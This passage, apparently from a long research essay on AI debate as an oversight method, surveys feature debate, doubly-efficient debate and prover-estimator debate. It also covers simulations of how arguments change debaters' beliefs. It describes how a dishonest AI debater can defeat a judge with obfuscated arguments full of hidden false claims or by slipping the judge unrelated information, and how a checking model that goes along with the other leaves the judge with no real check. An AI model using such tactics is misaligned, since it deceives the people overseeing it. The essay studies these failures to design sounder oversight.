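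The same experiment gives some evidence on whether a model can spot contradictions. Professional annotators and several models scored the transcripts on criteria such as whether a debater's reasons were consistent with each other and with the thesis. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, agreed with the annotators on consistency 81 percent of the time, its best result on any criterion. A smaller model, Phi-3.5, agreed with them no more often than chance. Much stronger models are available now, but Phi-3.5's result suggests that a judge can fail even to notice a contradiction, which is the easiest part of judging an internal refutation.

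Systems in which models argue with each other have started to list such moves explicitly. In *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026), challengers choose from a set of attacks. One is to show that one of the opponent's strongly held claims depends on others it rates as weak. Another is to press the opponent on things it has admitted it does not know. Both use the opponent's own statements against it, though they expose overconfidence more than outright contradiction.

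*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) proposes adding commitments to mathematical models of AI debate. The model it analyses, feature debate, has none. In this model, the world is a long list of features, such as the pixels of an image, and the debaters take turns revealing one at a time. The judge updates on each feature and settles on an answer after N rounds. The debaters never lie, because the judge could check a feature and punish the lie. If the answer depends on N features or fewer, the honest debater can reveal them all and the judge gets it right. If it depends on N + 1 features, the judge's error can be as large as possible.

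To show that a thousand pixels are all white, an honest debater who could only reveal pixels would have to reveal every one. If debaters could also make general claims and be held to them, the honest debater could say that all the pixels are white, and an opponent who disagreed would have to name one that wasn't. The judge could then settle the debate by checking that pixel.

In Kovařík and Carey's example, two debaters argue over whether a picture shows a dog or a cat, and the judge can inspect only one pixel. One debater says that the brown patch in the middle is the dog's ear. The other accepts that the patch is brown but says that it is the collar of a white cat. They continue until one of them makes a claim that conflicts with their answer or an earlier commitment, or that is specific enough for the judge to check. A conflict of either kind is an internal refutation, while a check by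 the judge is a ruling on a single disputed point. Kovařík and Carey thought that consistency should usually favour the debater who describes the world as it is. They called commitments critical to the success of debate but did not analyse a model that includes them. They suggested representing the world as a Bayesian network, which shows how the probability of each claim depends on others, but warned that such networks are hard to obtain and require a lot of computation.

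### Debaters who revise their beliefs

Handfield, García and colleagues (2025), in *Cooperative Dilemmas in Rational Debate*, studied what happens to debaters who argue from their own beliefs or their opponent's. Their model has two debaters and no judge. Each debater believes or disbelieves every proposition, so three propositions give eight possible positions, one of which is the truth. The debaters start from random positions.

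An argument has the form "P1 and P2, therefore P3" and rules out any position that accepts P1 and P2 but rejects P3. It has no effect on a debater who rejects either premise. A debater whose position is ruled out moves to the remaining position that requires changing the fewest beliefs, choosing at random between ties. In the basic version, debaters never make an argument that would rule out the truth.

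On each turn, a speaker is chosen at random, and the debate may then end. The main comparison of strategies uses a 0.8 chance of continuing, which gives an average debate of four turns. An argument about three propositions rules out at most one of the seven false positions, so a typical debate ends before several of them have been ruled out.

Suppose that P1, P2 and P3 are all true, and that one debater believes P1 and P2 but not P3. The other debater argues from P1 and P2 to P3. The first debater can respond by accepting P3, giving up P1 or giving up P2. Each response changes one belief, so the model picks one at random. One time in three, the debater ends up with three true beliefs. Two times in three, they drop a true premise to keep a false belief, and are left with one true belief. On average, they go from two true beliefs to one and two thirds, so a sound argument has made their beliefs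 less accurate. This is the problem that Vlastos raised, since the debater learns from the argument that the three beliefs don't fit together but not which one to change.

Averaged over the eight starting positions, a first attempt to refute a debater raises the expected share of true beliefs from 50 percent to about 54 percent. It helps because a debater with only false beliefs can't get any worse, and one with only true beliefs can't be refuted. Later refutations tend to help more, because the debater has fewer false positions left to move to.

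The debaters in the model follow fixed strategies. A debater may choose premises that they believe, that their opponent believes, that include at least one they disbelieve, or that include at least one their opponent disbelieves. The same four options apply to the conclusion, which gives sixteen strategies. Handfield and colleagues added a seventeenth, Exit, in which a debater refuses to take part and ends the debate for both. They sorted the other sixteen into groups by whose mind the arguments can change.

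| Premises | Conclusion the speaker believes | Conclusion the speaker disbelieves | Conclusion the opponent believes | Conclusion the opponent disbelieves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker believes all | conservative | bold | compromising | compromising |
| Speaker disbelieves at least one | conservative | conservative | refusenik | compromising |
| Opponent believes all | compromising | compromising | conservative | bold |
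| Opponent disbelieves at least one | refusenik | compromising | conservative | conservative |

Socrates used a bold strategy against Meletus, arguing from premises Meletus believed to a conclusion he disbelieved. The other bold strategy is to argue this way against oneself. In a debate about three propositions, a bold argument always refutes the person it is aimed at unless they already believe the truth. A conservative strategy always leaves at least one of the two debaters' beliefs unchanged, and a refusenik strategy can't change anyone's mind.

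The table has no row for shared premises because they are the overlap between the first row and the third. A debater who argues from claims both sides believe to a conclusion that only the opponent disbelieves follows four of the sixteen strategies at once, including the Socratic one. Handfield and colleagues did not test a strategy that requires the overlap, so their results don't directly show how well one would do.

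### Which pairings reach the truth

When debaters make no errors, accuracy is generally highest if at least one debater is bold. In a long enough debate, both end up with only true beliefs if each keeps refuting the other or each keeps refuting themselves. If both aim their arguments at the same debater, the other one may keep false beliefs. Two conservative debaters do much worse. Two refuseniks stay at 50 percent, the same as guessing, because neither ever changes their mind. Compromising strategies range from very good to poor, depending on the partner.

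Handfield and colleagues calculated these outcomes exactly for three propositions, which give 2,816 possible debate states. Four propositions would give about 2.5 million, so they simulated larger debates, running at least 200,000 for each pair of strategies.

If we add a judge to the smallest version, we can work out what they would learn from shared premises. Three eighths of randomly chosen pairs of debaters agree on exactly two of the three propositions. If both shared beliefs are true, only the debater who is right about the remaining proposition can argue from them, because the opposite argument would rule out the truth. A judge who accepts the shared beliefs then reaches the correct answer. If either shared belief is false, the rules allow both debaters to argue from them to opposite conclusions.

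Because the starting beliefs are random, both shared beliefs are true only a quarter of the time, and a judge who hears one argument and accepts its conclusion is right five times out of eight. The judge does better by hearing both sides. If the debaters can argue from the same shared beliefs to opposite conclusions, those beliefs can't both be true, and the judge knows not to rely on them. This works only if debaters never make an argument that rules out the truth, which a real judge can't enforce. Still, it shows that agreement between two debaters who know nothing is worthless as evidence, and that letting both argue from their shared beliefs can reveal that at least one of those beliefs is false.

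### The dilemma

The debaters in the model want true beliefs but dislike changing their minds. A debater's payoff is a weight w times the number of true beliefs they end up with, minus the number of times they changed a belief. A debater with a w of 4 would accept up to four changes of mind for one more true belief.

A debater whose position is refuted by the very first argument gains one seventh of a true belief on average and has to change their mind once, so that refutation taken alone is worth it only if w is greater than 7. Handfield and colleagues describe an ideal partner who would first eliminate all the false positions that the debater doesn't hold, and refute the debater's own position only when the truth was the only alternative left. The debater would then gain one true belief for every change of mind, which is worth it for any w above 1. Everyone would like such a partner, but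 eliminating positions can disturb one's own beliefs, so each debater would prefer the other to do it.

The researchers looked for pairs of strategies from which neither debater would gain by switching. Both refusing to debate is always such a pair, because once one side has left, nothing the other does matters. The other stable pairs depended on w. At a w of 2.5, both debaters would do better if both compromised than if both argued only from their own beliefs to their own beliefs. But each gains by switching to the self-protective strategy whatever the other does, as in the prisoner's dilemma. In every stable outcome at least one debater refuses to take part, and accuracy stays at 50 percent.

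At 4.5 there is a stable outcome in which one debater keeps refuting their own position, while the other argues from their own beliefs to conclusions that the opponent holds. Such an argument changes the second debater's mind only when the two disagree about the conclusion. The second debater does less of the work but benefits from the first's efforts, since any position that either of them rules out is ruled out for both. If both refuted themselves, they would end up with more true beliefs between them.

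At 9.5 both debaters refute themselves and the dilemma disappears. They would do equally well if each refuted the other, as Socrates did, because either way a coin toss on each turn decides whose position is attacked. But mutual refutation is not stable, because in this model refutation mostly benefits the person refuted. A debater who wants the truth this badly gains by attacking their own beliefs, since they are then refuted on every turn instead of about half of them.

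In AI debate, by contrast, a reward for one debater is a loss for the other, so a debater benefits directly from refuting its opponent and has no reason to attack its own case. Handfield and colleagues found that the payoffs of their two debaters always rose and fell together to some degree. Their dilemma arises because both debaters benefit from truth and each wants the other to make the sacrifice it requires, so it can't arise in AI debate. Their model's account of how arguments from each side's beliefs change what anybody can still believe does apply, because it doesn't depend on the payoffs.

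In a narrow range of w, debaters who care more about the truth end up with fewer true beliefs. Handfield and colleagues first set aside any strategy that never does better than some other one and sometimes does worse, which in this range removes the refusal to debate. No fixed pair of the remaining strategies is stable, so the debaters choose at random, as people do in rock-paper-scissors. Each must set the odds so that the other has no reason to prefer one option over another. If one debater comes to value the truth more, the other must frustrate that goal more often to keep this balance, so making debaters a little more truth-seeking doesn't always help.

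Handfield and colleagues also modelled debaters' errors by adding a chance that a bad argument is accepted and rules out the truth. After that, neither debater can ever fully recover it. Bold strategies keep producing arguments until only one position is left, so in long debates they become riskier than strategies that can end in stalemate. At high error rates, refusing to debate beats every other strategy over much of the range studied.

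### Betz's four strategies

Handfield and colleagues took their framework of positions and arguments from Betz (2013), in *Debate Dynamics*, a book-length set of simulations on whether controversy brings people closer to agreement and to the truth. Betz used four strategies. Kopecky (2022), in *Arguments as Drivers of Issue Polarisation in Debates Among Artificial Agents*, restates them from the book. In all four, the speaker argues for a conclusion that they believe themselves:

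- **Fortify** uses premises that the speaker believes.
- **Attack** also uses premises that the speaker believes, for a conclusion that the opponent rejects.
- **Convert** uses premises that the opponent believes.
- **Undercut** also uses premises that the opponent believes, for a conclusion that the opponent rejects.

Undercut is an internal refutation. The name can be confusing, because elsewhere in argumentation theory an undercutting argument disputes the step from premises to conclusion. An argument from premises that both sides believe, for a conclusion that the opponent rejects, counts as both an attack and an undercut, so here too the two overlap when premises are shared. Unlike the debaters in the 2025 model, Betz's debaters take strict turns and make a random argument when their strategy has none left. They therefore can't reach the stalemates that turned out to be useful when arguments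 contain errors.

Kopecky ran each of the four strategies 1,000 times with 50 agents and 20 propositions, and a fifth set of runs mixed the strategies at random. A run ended once the arguments had left no more than 16 of the roughly one million possible positions. Undercutting reached that point after 91 arguments on average, compared with 110 for convert, 126 for attack and 131 for fortify. Undercutting also forced agents to change their beliefs considerably more often. A valid argument need not change an opponent's beliefs if the opponent rejects its premises.

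Agents who argued from the other side's beliefs were also more likely to end with low polarisation. Kopecky measured polarisation by how unevenly the distances between agents' beliefs were spread and by how far the agents formed opposed camps. When the agents started in two completely opposed camps, convert and undercut reduced polarisation to medium levels, while attack and fortify did not appear to reduce it.

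These results are encouraging for a judge because an undercutting debater has a good chance of making opponents change their beliefs. But nothing in Kopecky's simulations steers opponents toward true beliefs, since the agents have no true position to find and their arguments only have to be consistent with one another. Kopecky also notes that low polarisation is not the same as agreement, so the results don't show how many premises two agents share at the end.

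## A proof in which every unchallenged step stands

Kopecky's agents had no truth to find, and Barnes and colleagues could not guarantee that an honest debater would win. Brown-Cohen and colleagues presented doubly-efficient debate at a machine-learning conference in July 2024, with a proof that the honest debater wins under stated conditions. One debater, A, carries out a long computation step by step. The other, B, can stop A once, at any step. The judge accepts every step that B lets pass and checks only the step where B stops A. This is nearly the shared-premises rule, except that only A makes claims and B can only accept or challenge them.

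The name means that the judge and the honest debater can both do their parts with a reasonable amount of computation. In the 2018 theory, the honest debater might have needed exponentially many steps.

### A long computation that consults people

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether caffeine improves learning in college students. She asks an AI to search the literature, discard studies with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomised trials that measure final exam performance after at least six weeks, and then do the statistics. Whether a study has a clear flaw is a matter of judgment, and people will disagree.

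Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore model human judgment as a random source of answers. Each answer is a randomly chosen person's reply to a yes-or-no question. If three quarters of people would call a study flawed, the answer to "Is this study flawed?" is yes with probability 3/4. The plan becomes a computation of T steps, each of which writes one bit, and some steps query this source. The last bit is the computation's answer, which must be right more than two thirds of the time.

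So the correct answer in this model is the one the plan would usually produce if real people answered every question in it. The judge could answer any single question and lacks only the time to answer them all. The judges in the physics debates also lacked concepts, which the model does not represent.

In the model, the debaters can predict human answers accurately because they have learned a great deal about what people think, but they may report those predictions dishonestly. The judge has to ask actual people, and only the judge's questions count as human effort.

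In classical complexity theory, a weak checker can verify one powerful system's claims about any problem in PSPACE without an opposing system. But those methods need a mathematically exact description of the task. Nobody has such a description of human judgment, and the classical theorems do not hold for computations that consult a source they can query but not inspect. Brown-Cohen and colleagues address this by adding a second system with an incentive to find errors.

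### The protocol

If people always gave the same answer to the same question, A could write out the whole computation, B could name a faulty step, and the judge could check it by asking at most one person. With random answers this no longer works, because A can defend almost any single answer as the one that happened to come up. So A has to state probabilities, and A can't be the one who decides which answer comes up. Each round goes as follows:

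1. A states the probability that the next bit is 1, given the earlier bits that this step depends on.
2. Each debater gets a random number between 0 and 1 from a copy of the other. They add the two numbers and, if the sum is more than 1, subtract 1.
3. The bit is 1 if the result is no greater than the probability A stated, and 0 otherwise.
4. B lets the step stand or stops the game.

Suppose A states that 75 percent of people would call a study flawed, and the copies give 0.8 and 0.45. The sum is 1.25, and dropping the whole number leaves 0.25. That is below 0.75, so the study is recorded as flawed and A leaves it out. Neither copy has seen the other's number, so the result is random as long as at least one of the two numbers is. Without this step, A could state every probability correctly and still choose whichever answer helped its case.

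If B never stops the game, A's last bit is the verdict. If B stops it, the judge collects many fresh answers to the question at that step and compares the share of yes answers with the probability A stated. B wins if the two are too far apart, and otherwise A wins. Some steps are mechanical and involve no question, so the judge can carry them out.

The judge checks whether A's probability for the disputed step is right given the earlier bits it depends on, but never checks those bits. *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result* (Irving, 2023) includes a short program for the protocol, with debaters named Alice and Bob. The line that adds a bit to the record has the comment "Bob accepts Alice's probability, so take the step". The premise both debaters accept is therefore that about 75 percent of people would call the study flawed, not that it is flawed, and another run might have kept the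 study in.

B can stop the game at the last step as easily as at the first, and the judge can always check the step in dispute. B's silence is therefore as good a reason to accept the last step as the first, so the last-word problem that worried Demski doesn't come up.

### How much small errors matter

The judge can only estimate a probability to within some margin, so A can be slightly wrong at every step, and a million small errors might add up to a wrong answer. The proof therefore covers only computations with a known stability constant, K. Let O be the real source of human answers and O′ any other source. The computation has stability constant K if

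|P(yes with O) − P(yes with O′)| < K × (the largest difference between O and O′ on any one question).

A computation that makes a thousand yes-or-no queries and outputs the answer to one of them, picked at random, has a K of about 1. If the probability of a yes shifts by one percentage point on every query, the probability that the computation outputs yes also shifts by one point.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast taking an average with asking whether the number of yes answers is odd. If nobody would say yes to any of a thousand questions, the number is zero, which is even. If one person in a thousand would say yes to each question, the number is odd about 43 percent of the time, so K is at least 432. They argue that such a computation is hardly worth doing accurately, because any survey of human opinion has errors as large as one in a thousand.

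But ordinary arguments can be just as fragile. If a conclusion depends on all of a thousand steps, and readers have a one in a thousand chance of rejecting each, the conclusion has a 37 percent chance of surviving. Brown-Cohen and colleagues open their paper with legal contracts, which are sound only if every passage is, and where a misplaced comma has cost companies millions.

The plan can often avoid this problem by asking several people to judge each passage and taking the majority verdict. If nine readers in ten would approve a passage, a small shift in opinion hardly ever changes the outcome. Majority voting doesn't help with passages that divide readers evenly, and those may be the ones worth arguing about.

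Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, defend a similar restriction for a later protocol. If a claim rests on the support of 50 of 99 published papers, one bad paper among the 50 overturns it. They think people should be very suspicious of an argument this sensitive when each piece of evidence depends on fuzzy human judgment.

### The constants at K = 1

The protocol sets d to 150 × K, rounded up. When B stops the game, the judge collects 192 × d² × log 100 answers and rules against A if their average differs from A's probability by 1/(4d) or more.

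The logarithm in the judge's number of answers is natural, so log 100 is about 4.605. The proofs by Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the Chernoff bound, by which the chance that an average of N random answers misses the true share by s or more is less than 2e^(−s²N/3). With the judge's number of answers and a margin s of 1/(8d), the bound becomes 2e^(−log 100). This equals the 1/50 the proof needs only if the logarithm is natural.

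With K = 1, d is 150, so the judge needs 192 × 150² × 4.605, or about 19.9 million, answers to check one step. The tolerance is 1/600, so if A said 75 percent of people agree, between 74.83 and 75.17 percent have to agree.

An honest A and the judge each estimate every probability to within 1/1200, so their estimates differ by less than 1/600. B makes its own estimate at every step and stops the game only if A's differs from it by at least 1/300. This threshold gives B a margin for error, because the judge will almost certainly also find a gap that large too large.

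The length of the computation, T, appears in the debaters' formula but not the judge's, because the debaters have to get every step right. They draw 192 × d² × log(100T) samples per step, all from their own predictions of what people would say.

| Steps in the computation | Human answers the judge needs | B's samples per step | B's samples in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 19.9 million | 49.7 million | 49.7 billion |
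| 1 million | 19.9 million | 79.6 million | 79.6 trillion |
| 1 billion | 19.9 million | 109.4 million | 109.4 quadrillion |

The judge also has to read where the disputed step is, which takes one more bit each time the computation doubles in length.

At K = 1 the debate needs about 20 million human answers. Running the computation directly, with a person answering every question, would take at most T answers, so the debate saves human effort only if the computation asks people more than about 20 million questions. The number of answers the debate needs rises with the square of K, reaching about 2 billion at K = 10. Brown-Cohen and colleagues promise savings whenever K grows more slowly than the square root of T, but with these constants, debating a computation of a billion steps saves effort only if K is below about 7.

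A less cautious proof could lower the numbers, but not to anything a team of raters could manage. Even an ordinary poll would need about 1.4 million answers to estimate an evenly split opinion to within 1/1200 with 95 percent confidence. The result is better read as describing how the number of answers grows than as a practical estimate of how many to collect.

### Why B's silence counts as evidence

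The theorem covers any yes-or-no problem that a computation with stability constant K can solve in T steps. If the right answer is yes, an honest A wins at least 3/5 of the time, whatever B does. If it is no, A wins at most 2/5 of the time against an honest B. The dishonest side may have unlimited computing power, while the honest side's work grows in proportion to K² × T × log T. At a 3/5 success rate, the judge would need the majority verdict of about 65 debates to be right 95 percent of the time.

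These fractions come from adding up the possible errors. Suppose the right answer is no and K is 1. The computation itself wrongly outputs yes up to 1/3 of the time. If A misstates some probability by 1/200 or more, B almost certainly notices and the judge almost certainly agrees with B. If A's errors are all smaller than that, A has in effect run the computation honestly on a slightly different population, whose answers differ from real people's by less than 1/150 on any question. Stability then guarantees that the chance of a final yes changes by less than 1/150. Adding 1/25 and 1/50 for sampling error brings the total to 2/5.

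The steps B accepts are therefore only approximately right, but the judge can rely on them because the conclusion doesn't depend on their being exact. A can also use this room for error to slip the judge information unrelated to the question, as Holland, Zhu and Xue showed in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026).

B's silence on a step is good evidence that the step is sound, because B can feasibly check it. A commits to one probability at a time, and B only has to estimate the same probability and compare. B also has a strong incentive to challenge faults, since stopping at a real fault wins the game about 98 percent of the time and stopping at a sound step loses it about as often. Because a single fault is enough to win, B never has to concede one point to pursue another, as honest debaters sometimes did under the OpenAI rules. By the time the judge looks at the disputed step,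 B has already checked all the earlier ones.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues use human judges only in training, when the two systems play this game against each other. Once the systems are in use, they still debate, but nobody judges the debate. Users trust A's output as long as B doesn't object, and there is no other safeguard.

*How to Avoid Debate*, a 2026 paper on checking one AI without an opponent, objects that debate assumes two equally able models, one of them truthful. This theorem holds even if the dishonest debater is far stronger, but the honest one has to predict people's answers to within a fraction of a percentage point, which would be hard for any model. The objection about truthfulness also seems right for systems in use. If training hasn't made B look for faults, or B has learned to go along with A, then B's silence isn't evidence that A's steps are correct.

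*Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization* is a computer-checked version of the main proof, written in the proof language Lean 4. It covers the correctness of the protocol and the number of questions each player asks, but not the other resources they use. It uses different constants and an outside source of random numbers instead of copies.

### Computations too long to write out

The theorem requires a computation that people could check step by step, given enough time. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post about the result, discusses the objection that some AI reasoning may not break down into such steps. It answers that human judgment and AI reasoning are both computations. According to the extended Church-Turing thesis, a simple idealised computer can imitate any computation with only a polynomial slowdown. If that thesis is true, a version that people can check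 should exist, but it may be far too long. If it takes the square of the AI's number of steps, a million steps become a trillion. The post gives the hypothetical example of a model that has learned quick rules of thumb from its training data, where a version that people could check might be as long as the data itself.

Li and colleagues describe the same problem for claims that debaters split into smaller claims. In doubly-efficient debate, the judge needs to ask only one question if human answers are not random, but A still has to write out every claim. If each claim splits into ten and this continues for ten levels, there are ten billion claims at the bottom. A could instead write out only the top level and expand whichever claim B disputes, but then the argument may contain faults that B can't find.

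### How few bits the judge has to read

*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) leaves out human judgment and studies how much of a debate the judge must read. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define a problem's debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits the judge must read to decide correctly. Their debaters have unlimited computing power, and every step is a simple logical operation.

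When A writes out a whole circuit of s operations and B disputes one, the judge reads log₂ s + 3 bits. For circuits with few layers, the debaters can instead work down from the output. Suppose A claims that an AND operation gives 0. One of its two inputs must then be 0, and A points to it. If that input comes from an OR operation, B can show that it is really 1 only by pointing to an input of the OR that is 1. They take turns like this until they reach a bit of the original question, which the judge can look up. The judge reads only that bit and one bit per layer.

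Many problems in PSPACE may have no circuit of manageable size, so for these A writes out the judge's own work instead of a circuit. The two sides first hold an ordinary debate, which a judge could settle by reading the whole transcript and doing a moderate amount of calculation. A then writes out every operation in that calculation, B points to one it says is wrong, and the judge checks that one. The judge accepts, without checking, the rest of this account of how they would have ruled.

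Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that this covers everything an ordinary debate can settle efficiently. For a question n bits long, the judge reads a number of bits proportional to log n. (To be exact, the result is about PSPACE/poly, a version of PSPACE that allows some extra advice for each length of question.)

The judge can't do much better than that. A judge who reads ℓ bits, choosing each one based on the bits already read, could only ever look at fewer than 2^ℓ positions. If the answer depends on all n bits of the question, ℓ must therefore be at least log₂ n. Letting the judge choose at random lowers this bound by at most three bits.

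For a million-bit question, the judge must read at least about 20 bits, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe as roughly what any problem requires. That description is a little generous, since their method needs 43 bits if the judge's calculation takes a trillion operations, but 43 bits is still very little to read.

But a judge who reads only a few bits may still have a lot of work to do. The judge in these proofs checks one AND or OR, which anybody can do. If the disputed step is whether people would call a caffeine study flawed, the judge can read it in a moment but needs millions of people's answers to settle it. B may also have to find the faulty step in an exponentially long computation, so its silence is informative only because the proof gives it unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether reading so few bits is still enough when the debaters' computing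 power is limited or the judge has to consult people.

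## Obfuscated arguments, where no one can find the premise to reject

In doubly-efficient debate, B's silence is good evidence because A writes out every step and B can check each one. Under the OpenAI rules, debaters write out only the branch in dispute, so the honest debater has to know which branch holds the mistake. In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported that a dishonest debater can often make this impossible with what they called an obfuscated argument, which supports a wrong answer with a large number of small claims, a few of them false. The honest debater knows that the answer is wrong, usually for some unrelated reason, but neither debater can tell which claims are false. An honest debater who accepts all the claims has to accept the wrong answer, and one who disputes a claim will probably pick a true one.

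### A ball on a string

Barnes and Christiano worked out such arguments for problems about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. As far as they could tell, they could have done the same for every physics problem they had studied. Each argument is a tree in which the answers to a few subquestions should together imply the answer above them. In one tree, the dishonest answer, "It speeds up", follows if two subquestions are both answered yes. Barnes and Christiano saw no easy way to find the flaw except by checking every subquestion, and at the early branches they could not tell which half of the tree contained it.

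A ball circling a pole keeps the same speed as its string winds round the pole and gets shorter, though it may seem that the ball should speed up, as spinning skaters do when they pull in their arms. In *Angular momentum conservation and energy considerations*, a thread on the website Physics Forums, someone asking about a similar puck calculated that its speed should double by the time the string had halved, but could not say where the extra energy came from. The answer was that the puck gains no energy, because nobody pulls the string in and so nothing does work on the puck.

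A dishonest debater who compared the ball to a skater would lose, because a physicist would challenge the comparison at once. This invented argument is harder to challenge. The string is one metre long, the pole is two centimetres thick, and the ball starts at five metres per second. The debater claims that the ball hits the pole within 11 seconds, and that it could not do so without speeding up. At least one of these claims must be false, since the ball doesn't speed up. A ball that keeps its speed takes 10 seconds, so the second claim is false. If the debater had said 9 seconds, the first would have been false instead. The opponent has to calculate the time to know which claim to reject, but a good physicist can do that in a few lines. The dishonest debater therefore needs many claims that are harder to settle.

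Barnes and Christiano gave a general recipe for obfuscated arguments. The debater chooses a claim that is probably true if their answer is right and about 50 percent likely to be true if it is wrong. They argue that the claim is true and that it implies their answer, then defend both of those statements in the same way, and so on.

They also gave a version in pure logic. To defend a false statement F, the debater picks a statement P that neither side can settle, and claims both P and "if P then F". Exactly one of these is false. To support P, the debater picks another unsettled statement, Q, and claims "if Q then P" and that this in turn implies P. To support "if P then F", the debater does the same with a third statement, R. Exactly one of the four resulting claims is false:

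| P | Q or R | The one false claim |
|---|---|---|
| False | Q is true | "If Q then P" |
| False | Q is false | That "if Q then P" implies P |
| True | R is true | "If R, then if P then F" |
| True | R is false | That "if R, then if P then F" implies "if P then F" |

After ten rounds of splitting there are 1,024 claims, one of which is false. An opponent who knew whether P was true would know which half to attack, and would need one more fact for each later round. So the trick depends on having enough statements that neither debater can settle.

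It is unclear how often real debaters could do this. Barnes told Filan that the team had come up with a number of these arguments and "eyeballed them", but had not robustly shown that the strategy works. When a reader of the original post asked whether other experts could find the flaws, Barnes replied that the team hadn't tested this systematically.

### One faulty step in a thousand

Suppose an argument depends on all 1,000 of its steps, and one of them, chosen at random, is faulty. Someone who checks ten random steps has a 1 percent chance of finding the fault. They would need to check 500 steps for a 50 percent chance and 950 for a 95 percent chance.

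Under the OpenAI rules, the honest debater can challenge one step and stake the debate on it. That step is sound 99.9 percent of the time, so the judge examines it and rules for the dishonest debater. If the honest debater instead concedes all 1,000 steps, the judge takes them as true and accepts the false conclusion. The judge applies the rule about shared premises correctly in both cases.

The judge's assumption that one debater is honest doesn't help here. The honest debater thinks each step is almost certainly sound, just as an author can believe every sentence in a book and still expect a mistake somewhere.

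Barnes and Christiano let debaters state probabilities and scored them by how much the judge's finding favoured one debater's numbers over the other's. Suppose the honest debater gives each step a 99.9 percent chance of being sound, and the dishonest one gives it 99.99 percent. With natural logarithms, the honest debater loses about 0.0009 points when the judge finds the step sound and gains 2.3 points when it is faulty. Over 1,000 debates, the honest debater loses about 0.9 points and gains 2.3 on average, and so comes out ahead. But almost all of the gain comes from a single debate that lands on the faulty step, and there is a 37 percent chance that none of the 1,000 does. Barnes and Christiano pointed out that anyone able to check so many steps could have the debaters write out their whole arguments and have a model look for errors.

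### True arguments of the same shape

A judge could refuse to believe any conclusion that depends on 1,000 unexamined steps. But a dishonest debater could then defeat a correct argument by insisting that one of its steps must be wrong and admitting that they don't know which. An honest debater who can't find the flaw in an incorrect argument would say the same, so the judge would see much the same debate in both cases. If the judge starts out undecided between a sound argument and one with a single faulty step, and finds ten random steps out of the 1,000 sound, the probability that the argument is sound should rise from 50 percent to only 50.25 percent.

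Barnes and Christiano illustrated this with RSA-2048, a large number that is the product of two primes nobody has found. A fast test can show that a number isn't prime without finding its factors. The honest debater uses this test and offers a proof that it works. The dishonest debater claims that the number has no prime factor below X and none above X, with X chosen so that both claims look equally plausible. One must be false, but anyone who could reliably say which, for any X, could factor the number. The dishonest debater then says that the proof of the test must also contain a mistake that nobody can find.

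They didn't think this example would fool a judge, since the honest debater could explain that a mistake in a short proof is much easier to find than the factors of a huge number. They were more worried about physics, where the honest arguments were long too. Two of their honest argument trees had around 30 subquestions each, with less than half of each tree written out. To favour the honest debater in these trees, the judge would often have needed to be at least 99 percent confident of a small claim, a level they thought was probably unreasonable.

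An expert's reason for an answer may be short. The physicist knows that nothing does work on the ball, but a judge who doesn't understand work needs a longer argument from simpler claims, and the physicist may be no better than anyone else at finding an error in it. Barnes gave Filan the example of a model that trusts a rule of thumb because it worked throughout training. The model could claim that the rule did well on each half of the training data, but if an opponent challenged one half, an honest model couldn't defend even a true claim by breaking it down further, because it would no longer have access to the examples.

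One commenter suggested that the honest debater start a debate about whether the opponent's argument is obfuscated. Barnes agreed that this was the obvious next step, but expected the honest debater's reasons to be hard to justify to the judge, because they would be of the form "this way of approaching the problem feels messy". *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explores another idea, in which the second debater sets related problems to test whether the first can solve problems of that kind. With factoring, the second debater could multiply two primes they chose and ask whether the product has a factor below some number. They would know the answer, which a bluffing opponent would not. The idea works in some of the post's examples and fails in others.

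### Estimating where the fault might be

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, proposed rules under which the opponent doesn't have to find the fault. The prover, A, breaks the claim down, and the estimator, B, only has to say how likely each part is to be true. At the start A answers the question yes or no, and B states the probability that the right answer is yes. Each round then goes as follows:

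1. A says whether B's latest probability is too low, too high or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
2. B gives a probability to every possible combination of true and false subclaims.
3. A random draw picks one combination according to those probabilities, and the rules work out whether the claim would be true in that case.
4. A gains if the result differs from B's earlier probability in the direction A named, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
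5. A picks one subclaim, and B's probability for it becomes the number in dispute in the next round.

In the last round, a human judgment replaces the random draw. Any evidence A supplies then comes from a copy of A that hasn't seen the debate, as in cross-examination. A also gets a small reward at the start if a random draw from B's first probability matches A's answer.

Suppose A defends the faulty 1,000-step argument by splitting it into ten blocks, each block into ten groups, and each group into ten steps. B is sure that the conclusion is false, so A earns nothing at first. B then states that exactly one of the ten blocks is faulty and that each is equally likely to be faulty. Every possible draw contains one faulty block, so the conclusion always comes out false, which matches B's estimate, and A again earns nothing.

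A picks a block that B has rated 90 percent likely to be sound, then a group rated 99 percent, and finally a single step rated 99.9 percent. If A insists that 99.9 percent is too low, A gains 0.001 points when the step is sound and loses 0.999 when it is faulty. The step is sound 999 times for every time it is faulty, so A's average gain is zero.

B has kept the argument from succeeding without knowing where the fault is. Under the OpenAI rules, the dishonest side wins if neither debater can find the fault, but here A earns nothing unless A can show that one of B's numbers is wrong in a particular direction. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare B to a code reviewer who may not find a bug but can doubt the code until its author supplies enough tests.

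The judge no longer gets a list of claims that both debaters accept as true. B gives each step a 99.9 percent probability and A can't fault that figure, so they agree only on how likely each step is. A thousand such premises don't determine how likely the conclusion is. If exactly one step is faulty, the conclusion is certainly false. If the steps are always either all sound or all faulty, the conclusion is 99.9 percent likely to be true. Each step has the same probability in both cases, so B has to give probabilities for combinations of steps.

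### Stability, and what it excludes

B can use the same numbers against a true argument. If all 1,000 steps are sound and B still insists that exactly one is faulty, A gains 0.001 points, compared with zero for a dishonest prover. That difference provides very little signal for training.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee a reward for the honest prover only if the argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever the answer to each subclaim changes with probability at most ε,

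P(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρ × ε.

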